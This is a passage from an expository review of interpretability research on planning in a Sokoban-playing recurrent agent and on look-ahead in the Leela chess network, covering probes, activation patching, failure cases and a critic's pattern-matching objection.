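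Pacing means walking in a cycle that returns the agent and every box to where they were. The network's memory still changes, because the network runs three ticks at every step. Suppose Carla leaves the depot before she has compared her routes and drives around the block until she has. The lap brings her no closer to the hospital, but she now knows where to turn. This only works with a memory. Without one, a network that always plays its highest-ranked move would choose the same move whenever it saw the same board, and would repeat the cycle forever.

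The definition of a cycle covers any walk that ends where it began, whatever its cause. On the medium levels, the agent made 13,702 cycles, or about 27 per 100 levels, excluding those that repeat the same states. Most begin within the first five steps, when the plan is least complete. This timing is what we would expect if cycles give the agent more time to think, but an agent that doesn't yet know where to go might also wander at the start for no benefit.

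Forcing the agent to think before it moves distinguishes these possibilities better. With six thinking steps at the start, about 75% of the cycles in the first five steps disappear, so the network mostly stops walking in cycles to gain time when it is given extra time to think.

The researchers also intervened whenever the agent was about to walk a cycle of *N* steps, holding it in place for *N* thinking steps before letting it continue.

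- In 86.74% of cases, the agent didn't start a cycle on the next step.
- In 82.39% of cases, it didn't start one during the next *N* steps either.
- In at least 60% of cases, it went on to pass through exactly the same states for at least 30 steps as it had after the original cycle.

The last result seems the most informative because the agent not only leaves the cycle, which any disturbance might cause, but also continues as if it had walked it. Thirty steps is the length of a typical solution, and a single different step would have counted as a failure. This suggests that in most cases standing still would have helped the agent as much as walking the cycle did.

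As expected, the plan also tends to be worse when a cycle starts, and it improves faster during the cycle. In the expanded paper, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues report that the F1 score of the box-direction probe rises by 1.40 percentage points per step inside cycles and by 0.84 points outside them, measured at steps equally far into other levels. Over a six-step cycle, the difference comes to about 3.4 points. Some of it may arise because a bad plan has more room to improve, since the comparison doesn't match steps by the initial quality of the plan.

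### How deliberate the pacing is

About a quarter of the early cycles remain even after six thinking steps. In a smaller DRC with one layer and one tick per move, about 40% remain. The researchers regard at least some of these as accidents, and they built a level that shows how one can happen. A single box stands next to its target, and the agent can reach the box equally well by going left or right. The agent walks three steps to the right, returns to its starting point, and then goes left. This counts as a cycle, but the agent seems only to have switched between two equally good routes. When the researchers used the agent-direction probe to strengthen one route, the agent followed it without turning back.

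They also trained a probe to detect from the activations whether the agent was in a cycle. Its F1 score was only 31.0%. A probe that always predicts a cycle would score 12.8%, which implies that the agent spends about 7% of its steps in cycles. The trained probe did far worse than the probes for the plan, and the researchers conclude that the network doesn't represent whether the agent is in a cycle.

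This refutes a strong version of the claim that the agent paces to gain time, in which the network decides to take a walk, keeps track of it and ends it when the plan is ready. A weaker version is still possible. Training may have taught the network not to push a box until some route to a target is strong enough. Until then the agent still has to move every turn, and steps that touch no box are the safest. Many such walks will end where they started. Pacing would then be useful, and training would tend to preserve it, but the network would have no separate representation of pacing for a probe to find. This explanation fits the results, but it remains a conjecture because nobody has yet identified the weights that would implement such a rule.

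### When pacing pays

Every step of a cycle costs the agent 0.1 points and delays all later rewards. Let *V*₀ be the return the agent can expect if it acts at once, and *V*₁ the return it can expect, counted from the moment it starts acting, if it has first thought for *n* steps. With the training discount of *g* = 0.97 per step, the *n* steps cost 0.1 + 0.1*g* + … + 0.1*g*ⁿ⁻¹, and everything after them shrinks by a factor of *g*ⁿ. Thinking pays if

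*g*ⁿ · *V*₁ − 0.1 · (1 − *g*ⁿ) / (1 − *g*) > *V*₀.

For six steps, *g*ⁿ is 0.833 and the condition becomes 0.833 · *V*₁ − 0.557 > *V*₀.

For example, suppose the agent can solve a level in 30 steps, with boxes reaching their targets at steps 8, 15, 22 and 30. After discounting, the boxes add 2.3 points, finishing adds 4.0 and the steps subtract 2.0, for a return of 4.3. If the agent locks the last box instead, the other three add 1.9 points and the steps until the level times out subtract 3.2, for a return of −1.3. This calculation uses a timeout of 105 steps; training ends a level after 91 to 120.

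If the agent is certain to fail when it acts at once, *V*₀ is −1.3, and six steps of thinking are worthwhile if *V*₁ exceeds −0.9. This requires only about a 7% chance that thinking will lead the agent to solve the level. If the agent is instead certain to succeed, *V*₁ would have to exceed 5.9, which is possible only if thinking shortens the rest of the solution by more than six steps. Six steps that make success certain but don't shorten the solution break even when the agent would already succeed about 77% of the time. Above that rate, they are worthwhile only if they also shorten the solution.

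Thinking on every level would therefore be a poor policy. If all medium levels were like this example, raising the solve rate from 76.6% to 81.3% would lift the expected return from 3.0 to 3.3, but the reward lost by thinking would bring it down to 2.2. Real medium levels vary in length, and thinking also shortens some solutions, so the exact figures will differ, but the gap is large enough that the conclusion probably holds. Training should favor an agent that paces on levels it is likely to get wrong and acts immediately on the others. The agent doesn't pace on every level, since it makes only 27 cycles per 100 medium levels, but we can't tell from this number whether it picks the right ones.

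The discount matters more here than the penalty of 0.1 points per step. Without the discount, solving the example level would be worth 11 points and failing it −7.5. An increase of 4.7 percentage points in the solve rate would then add 0.047 × 18.5 ≈ 0.87 points, more than the 0.6 points lost over six steps, so thinking would raise the undiscounted return even though it lowers the discounted one. Guez and colleagues give a penalty of 0.01 per step for their own agents, a tenth of the penalty in the replication. With that penalty and the same discount, almost all of the loss from thinking would come from the delay.

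Garriga-Alonso and colleagues suggest that an agent may get more reward on average by acting quickly, even if a premature push occasionally makes a level unsolvable, and the calculation supports this. In some of its failures, the agent may have stopped planning at about the point where more planning would no longer have increased its expected reward. Such failures come from a reward that depends on speed as well as success, so an agent with a better planning mechanism might still fail this way if trained with the same reward.

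### How the benefit changes during training

The network learns early in training to use extra thinking time. Bush and colleagues saved a copy of their agent after every million moves for the first 50 million. For each copy, they measured how well a probe could read the plan and how many more of 1,000 medium levels the agent solved when given five thinking steps. The two measures rose together, but this is weak evidence that the benefit comes from planning, since almost everything about a network improves early in training. Stronger evidence is that extra time starts to help the agent solve more levels at around the same stage as it starts to improve the agent's plans.

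Garriga-Alonso and colleagues compared their network's solve rate with eight thinking steps and with none throughout its two billion moves of training. By 70 million moves, the thinking steps gave a strong benefit. This benefit kept growing on the hard levels until the end of training but slowly declined on the medium levels.

They suggest two reasons for the decline. The network needs less thinking on easier levels as its rules of thumb improve, and it may also have learned to pace when it needs time. If so, the forced steps would add less because the agent already takes that time itself, and the smaller benefit would not mean that the network plans less. Counting how often the agent paces in cycles at successive stages of training would help to separate the two explanations.

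Extra thinking time may also help less on medium levels late in training because fewer of them remain unsolved. The network failed 52.1% of medium levels after 100 million moves but only 23.4% by the end of training, when it still failed 57.2% of hard levels. The remaining medium levels may also be ones where a few more ticks don't help. Even with six thinking steps, the finished network fails nearly one in five medium levels.

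## Where the Sokoban agent recovers and where it fails

A failed level shows that the agent made a fatal mistake, but not whether it can correct smaller ones or which part of its planning failed. To find out, researchers have changed the agent's plan midway through a level and tested the agent on levels unlike those it was trained on.

### Recovery from an imposed plan

Taufeeque and colleagues made a nearly empty level and edited the network's activations for the first four steps to indicate a roundabout route for a box. The agent pushed the box along this route until the researchers stopped editing at the fifth step, then switched to a shorter one. The researchers write that the agent usually finds a better plan once they stop enforcing a bad one, but they don't report how often.

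This kind of recovery is likely because the encoder starts new paths from the boxes' current positions at every tick, so a bad route has to keep competing with better ones. Flint's square-root program recovers similarly, still arriving at 1.414 after someone overwrites its guess.

Taufeeque and colleagues also suggest a less impressive explanation, that when the edits stop, the agent may be picking up the remains of its old plan instead of forming a new one. Their edits changed only the square under the box, and the other squares still held the old plan. Researchers could test this by erasing the plan on the whole board once, in the middle of a level, and checking whether the network rebuilds it.

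The same doubt applies to edits that would create an obvious deadlock, which often fail to change what the agent does. If the network really resists these edits, that robustness is useful, because the most harmful disturbances would have the least effect. In their study of the mechanism, Taufeeque and colleagues name deadlock prevention as one function of the negative values in the short-term channels, but they haven't isolated that function. Any such protection is incomplete, since the agent also makes levels unsolvable without interference.

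The experiments by Bush and colleagues show more directly whether the agent still reaches its goal. They steered their agent or a box onto a longer route, kept part of the edit in place for the whole level, and counted a success only if the agent also solved the level. The agent therefore recovered at least about 90% of the time when they disturbed its own path, but the minimum was as low as 56% when they disturbed a box's path. The true solve rates may be higher, because an agent that ignored the edit and solved the level by the short route counted as a failure. However, these levels were easy. In those that tested a box's path, three of the four boxes started right next to a target.

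Bush and colleagues also changed the board during play. In some levels they added a wall that blocked the obvious route for a box, and in others they removed a wall to open a better one. Walls never move in training, yet in the published examples the agent's plan changes to fit the new board. The researchers designed these levels by hand to illustrate the behavior, so the examples show that the agent can replan but not how reliably it does so.

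We know less about recovery on difficult levels. When Taufeeque and colleagues edited plans on those levels, they measured whether the agent's next action changed as intended, not whether the agent then solved the level.

### More boxes and larger boards

New levels of the same kind are the mildest test of how an agent handles unfamiliar situations. Guez and colleagues trained a DRC(3,3) on only 10,000 levels, and its success rate was 6.5 percentage points lower on new levels than on training levels. For the smaller DRC(1,1), the gap was 33.5 points.

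Networks trained with four boxes were also tested on levels with up to seven, on a grid of the same size. With seven boxes, the performance of DRC(3,3) fell by 3.5%, and that of DRC(1,1) by 18.5%. An earlier agent that simulates future moves with an explicit model of the game lost 34% in the same setup. Planning a separate route for each box probably helps here, since the network can handle a fifth box by starting one more path with the same kernels.

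Larger boards are a harder test, but the unmodified network can't run on them because its output layer only accepts ten-by-ten boards. Its three memory layers work on a board of any size because they apply the same kernels to every square. Taufeeque and colleagues therefore replaced the output layer with four probes, one for each move. Each probe uses the activations at a square to estimate whether the agent will make that move next. A formula then combines the estimates from all squares using their average, their maximum and the share that are positive. The replacement has only 135 parameters and correctly predicts the network's next move 77.9% of the time on medium levels.

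They ran this modified agent on a public collection of levels by many designers. It solved 221 of 486 levels that fit the original board (45%), 38 of 203 with one side longer than ten squares (19%), and 64 of 484 with both sides longer (13%). The largest levels it solved have nearly four times the area of a training board.

Larger levels are often also harder puzzles, which may be partly why the agent seems to do worse on larger boards in these figures. The results for individual sets make it easier to separate the effects of size and difficulty.

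| Set of levels | Number of levels | Solved without thinking steps | Solved with the best number of thinking steps | Solved among boards with both sides longer, without thinking steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dimitri & Yorick | 61 | 86.9% | 93.4% (2 steps) | no such boards |
| Sokoban Jr. 1 | 60 | 85.0% | 85.0% (0 steps) | 14 of 19 |
| Simple Sokoban | 61 | 55.7% | 62.3% (16 steps) | 24 of 51 |
| Microban | 155 | 31.0% | 31.6% (64 steps) | 1 of 17 |
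| XSokoban | 40 | 2.5% | 5.0% (128 steps) | 1 of 39 |
| Nabokosmos | 40 | 0% | 0% | no such boards |
| Sokoban | 50 | 0% | 0% | 0 of 48 |

The agent solves most of the large boards in Sokoban Jr. 1 but none of the 40 levels in Nabokosmos, where every board has at least one side of ten squares or fewer. Difficulty therefore matters at least as much as size. The agent does best on Dimitri & Yorick, a children's set with at most five boxes per level. It solves none of the 192 levels in six sets that Taufeeque and colleagues themselves found challenging.

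Some of the failures may come from the substitute output layer, which mispredicts the original network's move on more than a fifth of steps. Many of these differences are probably harmless, since two moves are often equally good, but a single wrong push can make a level unsolvable. Running the original output layer on the levels that fit its board, with walls filling any empty space, would show how much the substitution hurts performance.

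Other failures reflect the levels the network trained on. Guez and colleagues trained a DRC(3,3) directly on medium levels, and it solved 91.5% of levels at that difficulty, compared with 76.6% for the network that Taufeeque and colleagues trained on easier ones. The step penalty may also have differed, so the comparison isn't exact, but the same design can learn to solve many levels that this network fails.

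Guez and colleagues also compared a trained network with an explicit search program on their hardest levels. A nine-layer DRC trained on medium levels solved 80% of the hardest levels in less than 48 minutes. A tree search that used a small DRC to suggest moves solved 94% but took ten hours.

### A plan that fades with distance

Taufeeque and colleagues also designed levels to find the limits of the agent's planning. In their zig-zag levels, the boxes start on the left, the targets are on the right, and the only way across leads up and down through a series of lanes. The levels are long but simple, and the researchers can make them any size by adding and lengthening lanes. The agent solves them up to 15 by 15 squares, where there are five lanes. It fails at 16 by 16 and above, however many thinking steps it gets, because it finds a way to push the boxes through only some of the lanes.

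A level designer who looks for weaknesses can act as the opponent that Sokoban otherwise lacks. The agent fails every zig-zag level above a certain size, even though the pattern is simple.

In their study of the mechanism, Taufeeque and colleagues explain this failure using the 20 by 20 level in which the network backs out of a dead end. When they enlarge the level to 30 by 30 or 40 by 40 squares, the network fails. On the largest version, the values in the box channels shrink as the path gets longer, and the plan doesn't extend beyond 10 to 15 squares. The training boards have only eight by eight free squares, so training never required kernels strong enough for longer distances.

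Extra thinking doesn't help because more ticks let a path extend further but don't restore the signal it loses at every square. In a simplified calculation where each one-square extension passes on 80% of the previous value, 0.8¹⁵ ≈ 3.5% of the original signal is left after 15 squares, which is probably too weak to connect with anything.

If this is the cause, stronger kernels should fix the failure. The researchers multiplied the weights that update and maintain the hidden state, which include the plan extension kernels, by 1.2 and left everything else unchanged. Without further training, the network then solved zig-zag levels up to 25 by 25 and the level with the dead end up to 40 by 40. In the simplified calculation, each square would now pass on 0.8 × 1.2 = 96% of the signal, leaving about 20% after 40 squares.

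The paper's main text says that the 40 by 40 level needed a factor of 1.4, but the appendix attributes the success to 1.2 and gives 1.4 as an example of a factor that is too large. With 1.4, the plan got stuck in a loop, and the values on other squares changed chaotically at every step. The appendix is more detailed and probably correct. The simplified calculation also makes a failure at 1.4 plausible, because each square would then pass on 112% of the signal. The signal for a wrong path would grow as it spread, and the negative value from a dead end would not easily displace it.

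In the best available test of what causes one of the agent's failures, the researchers found a weakness in the mechanism and changed the weights to correct it, and the failure disappeared. They used the same substitute output layer before and after the change, so that layer can't have caused the agent to fail on these levels.

The explanation still has gaps. When the researchers strengthened only the kernels of the path channels, the repair worked less well, so other channels must also help carry the plan over long distances. It's unclear why the limit for zig-zag levels is exactly 15 by 15. A route through five lanes of that height is much longer than 15 squares, so the agent must already be extending its plan as it goes. Fading alone doesn't explain why this stops working with one more row and column. Even the repaired network fails on much larger boards, where its plan again fades before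 it is complete.

### When longer thinking loses a level

Taufeeque and colleagues found that the agent solves one level from the public collection with 0 to 16 thinking steps but fails with 32 or more. It needs at least 32 steps to solve another level and 128 to solve a level from XSokoban, so no single number of steps would solve all three. On most sets of levels, two to four thinking steps help somewhat and further steps add nothing.

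Thirty-two thinking steps give the network 96 ticks on an unchanged board. This is unfamiliar because in training the board changes after every move unless the agent walks into a wall or a box it can't push. The memory may therefore drift into states that the kernels weren't trained to handle. Bush and colleagues saw something similar in levels without an agent, where the board also stays the same and a finished plan sometimes disappeared after many steps.

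The plan might also stay complete but get worse. During a long wait, the competition between directions could settle on another route that makes the level unsolvable. The cause is still unknown, but reading the plan after 16 and after 32 steps would distinguish these explanations, because a fading plan would have gaps, while a bad one would be complete but wrong.

Recurrent networks trained on small mazes and run for more iterations on larger ones have a similar problem. *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks* (Bansal, Schwarzschild et al., 2022) addresses what it calls overthinking, in which a network reaches the right answer and then loses it if it keeps running. One of the paper's remedies is to show the network the maze again at every iteration. The DRC already does the equivalent, because every layer receives the encoded board at every tick, but this doesn't stop it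 from failing the level after 32 thinking steps.

The maze networks also show why success on larger boards is weak evidence of a general algorithm. In *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks*, Knutson, Rabeendran and colleagues (2024) found that networks that could solve larger mazes often failed when properties other than size were changed. Taufeeque and colleagues cite their argument that such networks don't implement a correct algorithm. The DRC is a less extreme case, because it extends, prunes and connects paths in a way that makes sense on any board. However, its weights make this procedure reliable only over the distances that occurred in training.

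### Two boxes for one target

In one medium level, the agent pushes a box onto the target on the right, pushes it off again, and puts another box on the same target. It repeats this indefinitely. The agent gains no net reward from the repetition, because it loses the point it earned for placing a box when it pushes that box off.

Taufeeque and colleagues compare this loop to Sussman's anomaly, a problem Gerald Sussman described in 1973. Block C sits on block A, and block B is beside them on the table. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. A planner that pursues one part of the goal at a time might first take C off A and put A on B. To put B on C, it then has to take A off again, which undoes the first part. If it starts by putting B on C, it buries A under both blocks and has to remove them to reach A. The solution is to interleave the steps by putting C on the table, then B on C, then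 A on B.

The agent's loop resembles the Sussman anomaly in that progress with one box undoes progress with the other, but the cause may be different. In Sussman's problem, both parts of the goal are correct and only the order of the steps is wrong. In this level, the agent seems to have assigned two boxes to one target, so no order of moves would make its plan work.

A plausible explanation is that the network handles boxes separately. The known mechanism has no rule that reserves a target for one box. The network does represent which targets are full. One channel in the third layer has high values on open targets and negative values on filled ones, and it identifies filled targets with an F1 score of 93.0%. Either this information doesn't reach the kernels that start a path, or it has too little effect on them in this level.

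Taufeeque and colleagues haven't tested any of these explanations on the level itself. They report that such loops are rare and that the network usually resolves conflicts between boxes. This fits the example from Bush and colleagues in which the network redirected one of two boxes heading for the same target. So the network must have some way of assigning boxes to targets, but nobody has found the weights responsible. Finding them would let researchers try strengthening them to see whether the loop disappears, as they did with the fading plans.

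### The order of the boxes, and levels already lost

A complete solution also has to specify when each box moves. Taufeeque and colleagues point out that the plan read by the box-direction probe shows where the boxes will go but not in what order. Edits based on the next-box probe rarely work, so the network may store the order in a form that this probe misses, or it may not store the order at all, and the agent may turn to whichever box currently has the strongest route.

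The second possibility would explain the premature pushes that thinking steps prevent. It might also explain why the agent does so badly on the hardest sets, where a player often has to move one box part of the way, move another, and then return to the first. The agent can sometimes do this. In their study of the mechanism, Taufeeque and colleagues describe it switching from one box to another and back to save walking.

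No one has yet tested whether a poor sense of order causes the failures, but much of the necessary data exists. The researchers have published A* solutions to the standard levels. They could sort these levels by how often the shortest solution switches between boxes, then compare the agent's solve rates among levels with solutions of equal length. If order is the problem, the solve rate should fall as the number of switches rises.

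After the agent makes a push that leaves a level unsolvable, it walks in cycles until time runs out. That push is the mistake that matters. The cycling doesn't show a failure to pursue the goal, because no move can achieve the goal anymore and the agent has no action that ends the level. Every step carries the same penalty, and pushing a box off its target carries an extra one, so walking in circles is about as good as anything else the agent could do.

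Taufeeque and colleagues describe the agent as recognizing that the level is locked, but cycling alone doesn't show this. An agent might also wander in a solvable level if its plan has no complete route. The network's estimate of future reward would be better evidence. If the network detects the deadlock, this estimate should drop sharply after the push that locks the level, to about the sum of the remaining step penalties and the reward still available from the other boxes.

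## Look-ahead in a chess network that moves without search

Unlike the Sokoban agent, which can gain computing time by pacing, the Leela network runs once for each position and carries no activations over to the next move. Any look-ahead must therefore happen in a single pass through its 15 layers. Jenner and colleagues found the first evidence of this look-ahead, on a narrow selection of puzzles. Later work extended the result to longer lines of play, but a critic argued that a network that only recognizes patterns would produce the same measurements.

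### The network, its training and its strength

The Leela network is a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, and has 109 million parameters. A language model splits text into short pieces called tokens and keeps a separate list of activations for each. The Leela network's tokens are the 64 squares of the board, and it keeps a list of 768 numbers for each. The input specifies which piece stands on a square and which other squares some piece could reach from there in one move, so the network doesn't have to learn the board's geometry.

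Each layer has 24 attention heads, which pass information between squares. Each head computes a 64 × 64 table of weights that determine how much each square takes in from every other square. An attention head can carry information across the whole board in one layer, whereas the kernels in the Sokoban agent carry it one square at a time.

After the last layer, the value head combines information from all 64 squares into probabilities of a win, a draw and a loss. The policy head scores each move using only two squares, the one the piece leaves and the one it lands on (the target square). This led Jenner and colleagues to guess that the network also stores future moves on the squares they involve.

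In training, the policy learns to imitate a tree search that plays against itself. If *v*(*m*) is the share of the search's visits that went to move *m*, and *p*(*m*) is the probability the policy gives it, training reduces the loss

−Σ *v*(*m*) · log *p*(*m*),

which is smallest when the two agree. Suppose the search spent 90% of its visits on a knight sacrifice. If the policy gives the sacrifice only 5%, this move adds 0.9 × 3.0 = 2.7 to the loss, but if the policy gives it 90%, it adds only about 0.1. Training therefore strongly rewards the network for finding moves that the search found by calculation.

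The original network also receives earlier positions from the game as input. Jenner and colleagues retrained it to use only the current position so that they could alter a single board in their experiments. The retrained network played as well as the original.

The network is a strong player even without search, but estimates of its strength differ. Jenner and colleagues cite a Lichess bot that uses only the policy of a slightly smaller Leela network and has reached ratings over 2600 in blitz and rapid games. When Sandmann and colleagues put the network itself on Lichess, it reached only 2099 in blitz and 2237 in rapid. The gaps are large, since on the usual scale a player rated 400 points higher should score about 91%.

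How the bot chose its opening moves may explain part of the difference. To vary the games, Sandmann and colleagues had it pick its first five moves at random, weighted by the policy's probabilities. In a separate tournament, picking every move this way lowered the network's rating from 2268 to 1367. The network solves 88.6% of a general set of 10,000 Lichess puzzles.

### Which puzzles, and why

A strong network can find many good moves from learned patterns alone, so Jenner and colleagues looked for positions where those patterns should fail. They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles and kept those that met three conditions.

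- A much weaker network with 390,000 parameters gives no more than 10% probability to any of the moves the player has to find.
- The Leela network gives each of these moves at least 50%.
- The opponent's reply is easy to predict, in that even the weak network gives it at least 50%.

The first condition removes puzzles that can be solved with simple patterns. The other two ensure that researchers know which line to look for inside the network. If the Leela network fails a puzzle, it might be following any of many wrong lines. If the opponent has two good replies, the player's next move depends on which one the opponent chooses.

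About 22,500 puzzles remained, or 2.5% of the original set. The conditions concern only what the two networks output, so they don't guarantee that a test will find future moves inside the Leela network. But they do favor positions where the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the player's first move, usually because the player has sacrificed a piece there. This happens in 83% of the remaining puzzles, compared with 47% of the original set. The effects that Jenner and colleagues found are generally weaker in puzzles where the two squares differ.

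### One combination inside the network

The knight sacrifice from the first section is one of these puzzles. White's knight moves to g6, a pawn takes it, and on the third move White's rook goes from d4 to h4, giving checkmate. If the network looks ahead, the square h4 should affect its choice of the knight move, even though the knight never goes there.

Jenner and colleagues tested this with activation patching. For each puzzle, they generated a few hundred altered positions by adding or removing a pawn or moving another piece. From these, they chose one that lowers the Leela network's probability for the correct move to below 10% but changes the weak network's preferences as little as possible. In this puzzle, the altered square is h6, which lies between h4 and the black king on h8, so a piece there blocks the mate.

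They then patched one square and one layer at a time. In an early layer, patching h6 does the most damage, as expected, since only h6 differs in the input. In the middle layers, h4 matters most. In a late layer, g6 matters most, and this is where the policy head reads off the knight move. So information about the blocked file seems to reach the square of the future rook move before it affects the knight move.

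The pattern also holds on average. At layer 10, patching the target square of the third move lowers the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. The largest effect in each puzzle from any other square, excluding the altered square and the first move's target, averaged only 0.55. Jenner and colleagues found no similar effect for the opponent's move. They aren't sure why, but the reply may be too obvious in these puzzles to need much computation.

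The information on h4 must still reach g6 to influence the choice of the knight move. When Jenner and colleagues patched the attention heads one by one, head 12 in layer 12 (L12H12) had by far the largest average effect. Its attention table has 4,096 entries, one for each ordered pair of squares. In 29.8% of puzzles, the largest entry is the one that sets how much information the first move's target square receives from the third move's target square.

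Setting this single entry to zero lowers the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, enough to reduce a 50% probability to less than 18%. In the knight puzzle, the entry is the direct link from h4 to g6. Removing the other 4,095 entries together does much less damage, except in puzzles where the first two moves land on different squares, where it does more. Removing the single entry has a large effect in only a minority of puzzles, so the network must usually have other ways to find the move.

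Other heads seem to compute the consequences of future moves. Jenner and colleagues found 78 heads whose weights resemble the legal moves of a knight, bishop or rook. In puzzles with more than three moves, they took the heads for the piece that makes the third move and blocked them from carrying information out of that move's target square, except to the piece's starting square, so that the network could still represent the move itself. The log odds of the correct first move fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles. Applying the same block to the heads for other pieces, or at a random square, had little effect. In the knight puzzle, the block would stop the rook heads from carrying information from h4 to the black king's square, though that puzzle is too short to have been part of the experiment.

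Finally, Jenner and colleagues trained a probe to read the third move directly. Given the target square *t* of the first move, it scores every square *y* by

(*U* · *h*(*y*)) · (*V* · *h*(*t*)),

where *h* stands for the activations on a square, and *U* and *V* are matrices that the probe learns. L12H12 computes its own weights in a similar way. In our puzzle, the probe would start from g6 and should give h4 the highest score. A second probe then takes h4 and predicts that the piece will come from d4. The probe for the target square is right in 92% of new puzzles when it reads the activations after layer 12, compared with 15% for the same probe on a network with random parameters.

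These results don't fully meet the definition of a causally represented plan, which requires that editing the plan change the behavior to match. In *38.3*, a podcast interview about the project (Filan, 2024), Jenner said that subtracting the probe's direction often makes the network play worse, but so do random changes of similar size. He had no results showing that adding a direction made the network choose a particular different move. The patching and attention experiments show that the network's play depends on information from the squares of future moves. In the Sokoban agent, researchers could also insert a new route, and the agent often pushed the box along it.

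Jenner also told Filan that some of the selected puzzles show no effect, though the effects are often large where they occur. He and his colleagues could explain many of the exceptions individually, but he admitted that these explanations shouldn't necessarily convince readers.

### Longer lines

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, applied the same methods to the same network on longer puzzles, including about 2,200 with seven moves. Patching the target square of the fifth move often affected the network's choice of first move, and patching that of the seventh still had a small effect. The seventh move is the player's fourth, so the effect extends to three of the player's own moves after the one being chosen.

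The claim that the network considers moves up to the seventh holds only in a weak sense. In the seven-move puzzles for which Cruz reports probe results, the probe decoded the seventh move only slightly better from this network than from a random one. Cruz describes the seventh move as near the limit of the network's look-ahead.

How much a future move matters depends strongly on the exchange that leads to it. It matters most when the opponent captures on the square the player has just moved to and the player then moves somewhere else, as in the knight puzzle. It matters less when the three moves land on three different squares, and least when the player's later move lands where the opponent has just moved, perhaps because the network can predict such recaptures without much calculation.

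This ordering holds for the third and fifth moves, and less clearly for the seventh. L12H12 also carries information back from the fifth move to the first in certain kinds of exchange. The network seems to reuse one mechanism at several points in a line, so it doesn't need to learn each long combination separately. But L12H12 matters most when the line ends in checkmate, while another head in the same layer matters more when it doesn't. In some types of puzzle, no single head stands out. Cruz concludes that one can't tell from the results whether the network truly plans or matches sophisticated patterns.

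### Two lines at once

Each of these experiments follows a single line of play. To test whether the network compares lines, Cruz needed puzzles in which it gives two first moves at least 30% probability each and predicts a clear continuation after both. Only about 600 of some four million Lichess puzzles met these and several other conditions.

When Cruz patched the third move of one line, the probability of the first move of the *other* line often rose. We would expect this if the network compares the two lines, but it could also happen because the probabilities of all moves must add up to 100%, so when one move loses probability, others gain it. Suppose moves A and B each have 45% and all other moves share 10%. If a patch lowers B's score (the number the network converts to a probability) by 1, B falls to about 23% and A rises to about 63%, even though A's score hasn't changed.

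The result is therefore better evidence that the network represents two lines than that it compares them. L12H12 also seems to carry information back along each line separately. The only comparison may be in the last step, where the policy head gives the higher-scoring move the higher probability. This would still count as search in the broad sense if each score reflects an evaluation of where its line leads, but not if it only reflects how familiar the line looks.

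Jenner told Filan about an unpublished trial that avoids this problem by measuring the value head, whose output isn't divided among moves. In a few puzzles with two ways to start a mating sequence, the network still predicted a win when the researchers interfered with one of them. Interfering with both lowered the prediction by more than the two separate effects combined. Jenner took this as a sign that the network treats either line as enough to win.

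A simpler explanation is that the network only adds up evidence, and a probability near 100% barely changes until much of the evidence for it is removed. Suppose the log odds of winning are 6, and each interference subtracts 4. The probability falls from 99.8% to 88% after one interference and to 12% after both. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers could measure the value head's scores before it converts them to probabilities, and they would need more than a few puzzles.

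### Look-ahead or patterns several moves long

The main objection applies even to the results on a single line. A critic first raised it in the comments on the post announcing Jenner and colleagues' findings, using the knight puzzle as an example. A network might learn that a knight move to g6 is often good when the black king is on h8, a queen or bishop covers g8, and a rook can reach the h-file. With more training, it would learn exceptions, for example that the move fails if a black knight on g2 guards h4 or a black bishop on d2 can drop back to h6.

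Such a network would also need information about h4, so patching that square would make it play worse too. It might also move that information to g6 and allow a probe to read the rook move. The critic calls this recognizing a multi-move pattern, and says a human player would make this knight move instantly in a fast game. The critic uses "look-ahead" to mean going through the future positions and judging them, which should also work for combinations that never occurred in training.

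In September 2024, the critic published a test of this idea on the forum LessWrong, *Evidence against Learned Search in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*. The test uses composed chess problems, which people design to be surprising and which look unlike positions from games. From 193,704 problems on the website of a German association for chess composition, the critic kept the 1,895 in which White has exactly one winning move. Of these, 1,274 are forced mates in fewer than ten moves, counting only White's turns.

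The network chose the right first move in slightly more than half of the problems. It solved longer mates more often than shorter ones, although longer mates should be harder if it found them by looking ahead. Its value head should also have predicted a win in that case, but when the network chose the right move in a mating problem, the value head gave White only about a 40% chance of winning, whatever the length of the mate. When the network chose a wrong move, the estimate was about 30%. If White was far behind in material, the estimate fell to about zero even in problems where the network chose the right move.

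The result on length is the weaker of the two. As the critic points out, short problems probably have more surprising first moves, so short and long problems differ in more than length. A mate in eight also takes 15 moves, counting both sides' turns, which is far more than the seven that Cruz considers near the network's limit. A network that looks a few moves ahead could still fail to calculate such a mate.

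The low winning estimates are harder to explain, because they also occur in the short mates. The critic found little difference between solved and unsolved problems even when comparing the full distributions of the estimates, which would show high estimates that an average of 40% could hide. In most of the solved problems, the network evidently picks the right move without detecting that it wins.

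Jenner replied that the problems are probably so hard that the network often finds the first move partly by luck, because the move looks natural. He and his colleagues had removed such cases by discarding puzzles the weak network could solve. The critic had considered a similar filter but expected readers to object that it deliberately selects positions networks are bad at. Jenner and his colleagues found that their results on the filtered Lichess puzzles also hold for the value head, which suggests that future moves affect the network's evaluation of those positions as well as its choice of move.

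The two sets of results are compatible because the network can use future moves in tactical positions from ordinary games without having a procedure that works equally well in composed problems. A fully general procedure should work in both, since the rules are the same. The critic's experiment therefore also tests robustness in unfamiliar situations, and the network's evaluation mostly fails that test.

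Part of the disagreement is about where pattern recognition ends. Jenner describes a continuous range, starting with a network that learns the knight sacrifice only for these exact squares. It might then learn the mirror image, then that the pawn on h7 can't safely capture anything on g6, and eventually a rule for all rook mates. He places the Leela network somewhere in the middle, citing attention heads that do the same job in many positions. The critic accepts that the network has general circuits for how pieces move, but thinks these may only provide inputs to a large stock of patterns.

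The critic proposed an experiment that could separate the two views. Researchers would train a network to predict both the best move and whether the position contains a forced mate, but leave one type of mate out of the training for mate detection. A network that looks ahead could still recognize the omitted type by following its own predicted moves to the end. Jenner expected the network to recognize a narrow type of mate whether or not it looks ahead, because the two tasks share most of their computation. A broad type, such as all mates along the back rank, would therefore be a better test.

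I think the evidence for look-ahead on the selected puzzles is good. Jenner told Filan that the project had settled for a broad notion of look-ahead, in which the network represents its likely future moves and uses them to choose the present one. The probe and the patching support look-ahead in this sense well. A stricter notion also requires the network to compute what those future moves lead to. The piece heads are the best evidence that it does, because the cut leaves the third move in place and blocks only what follows from it. Sandmann and colleagues found similar effects in puzzles that the network gets wrong.

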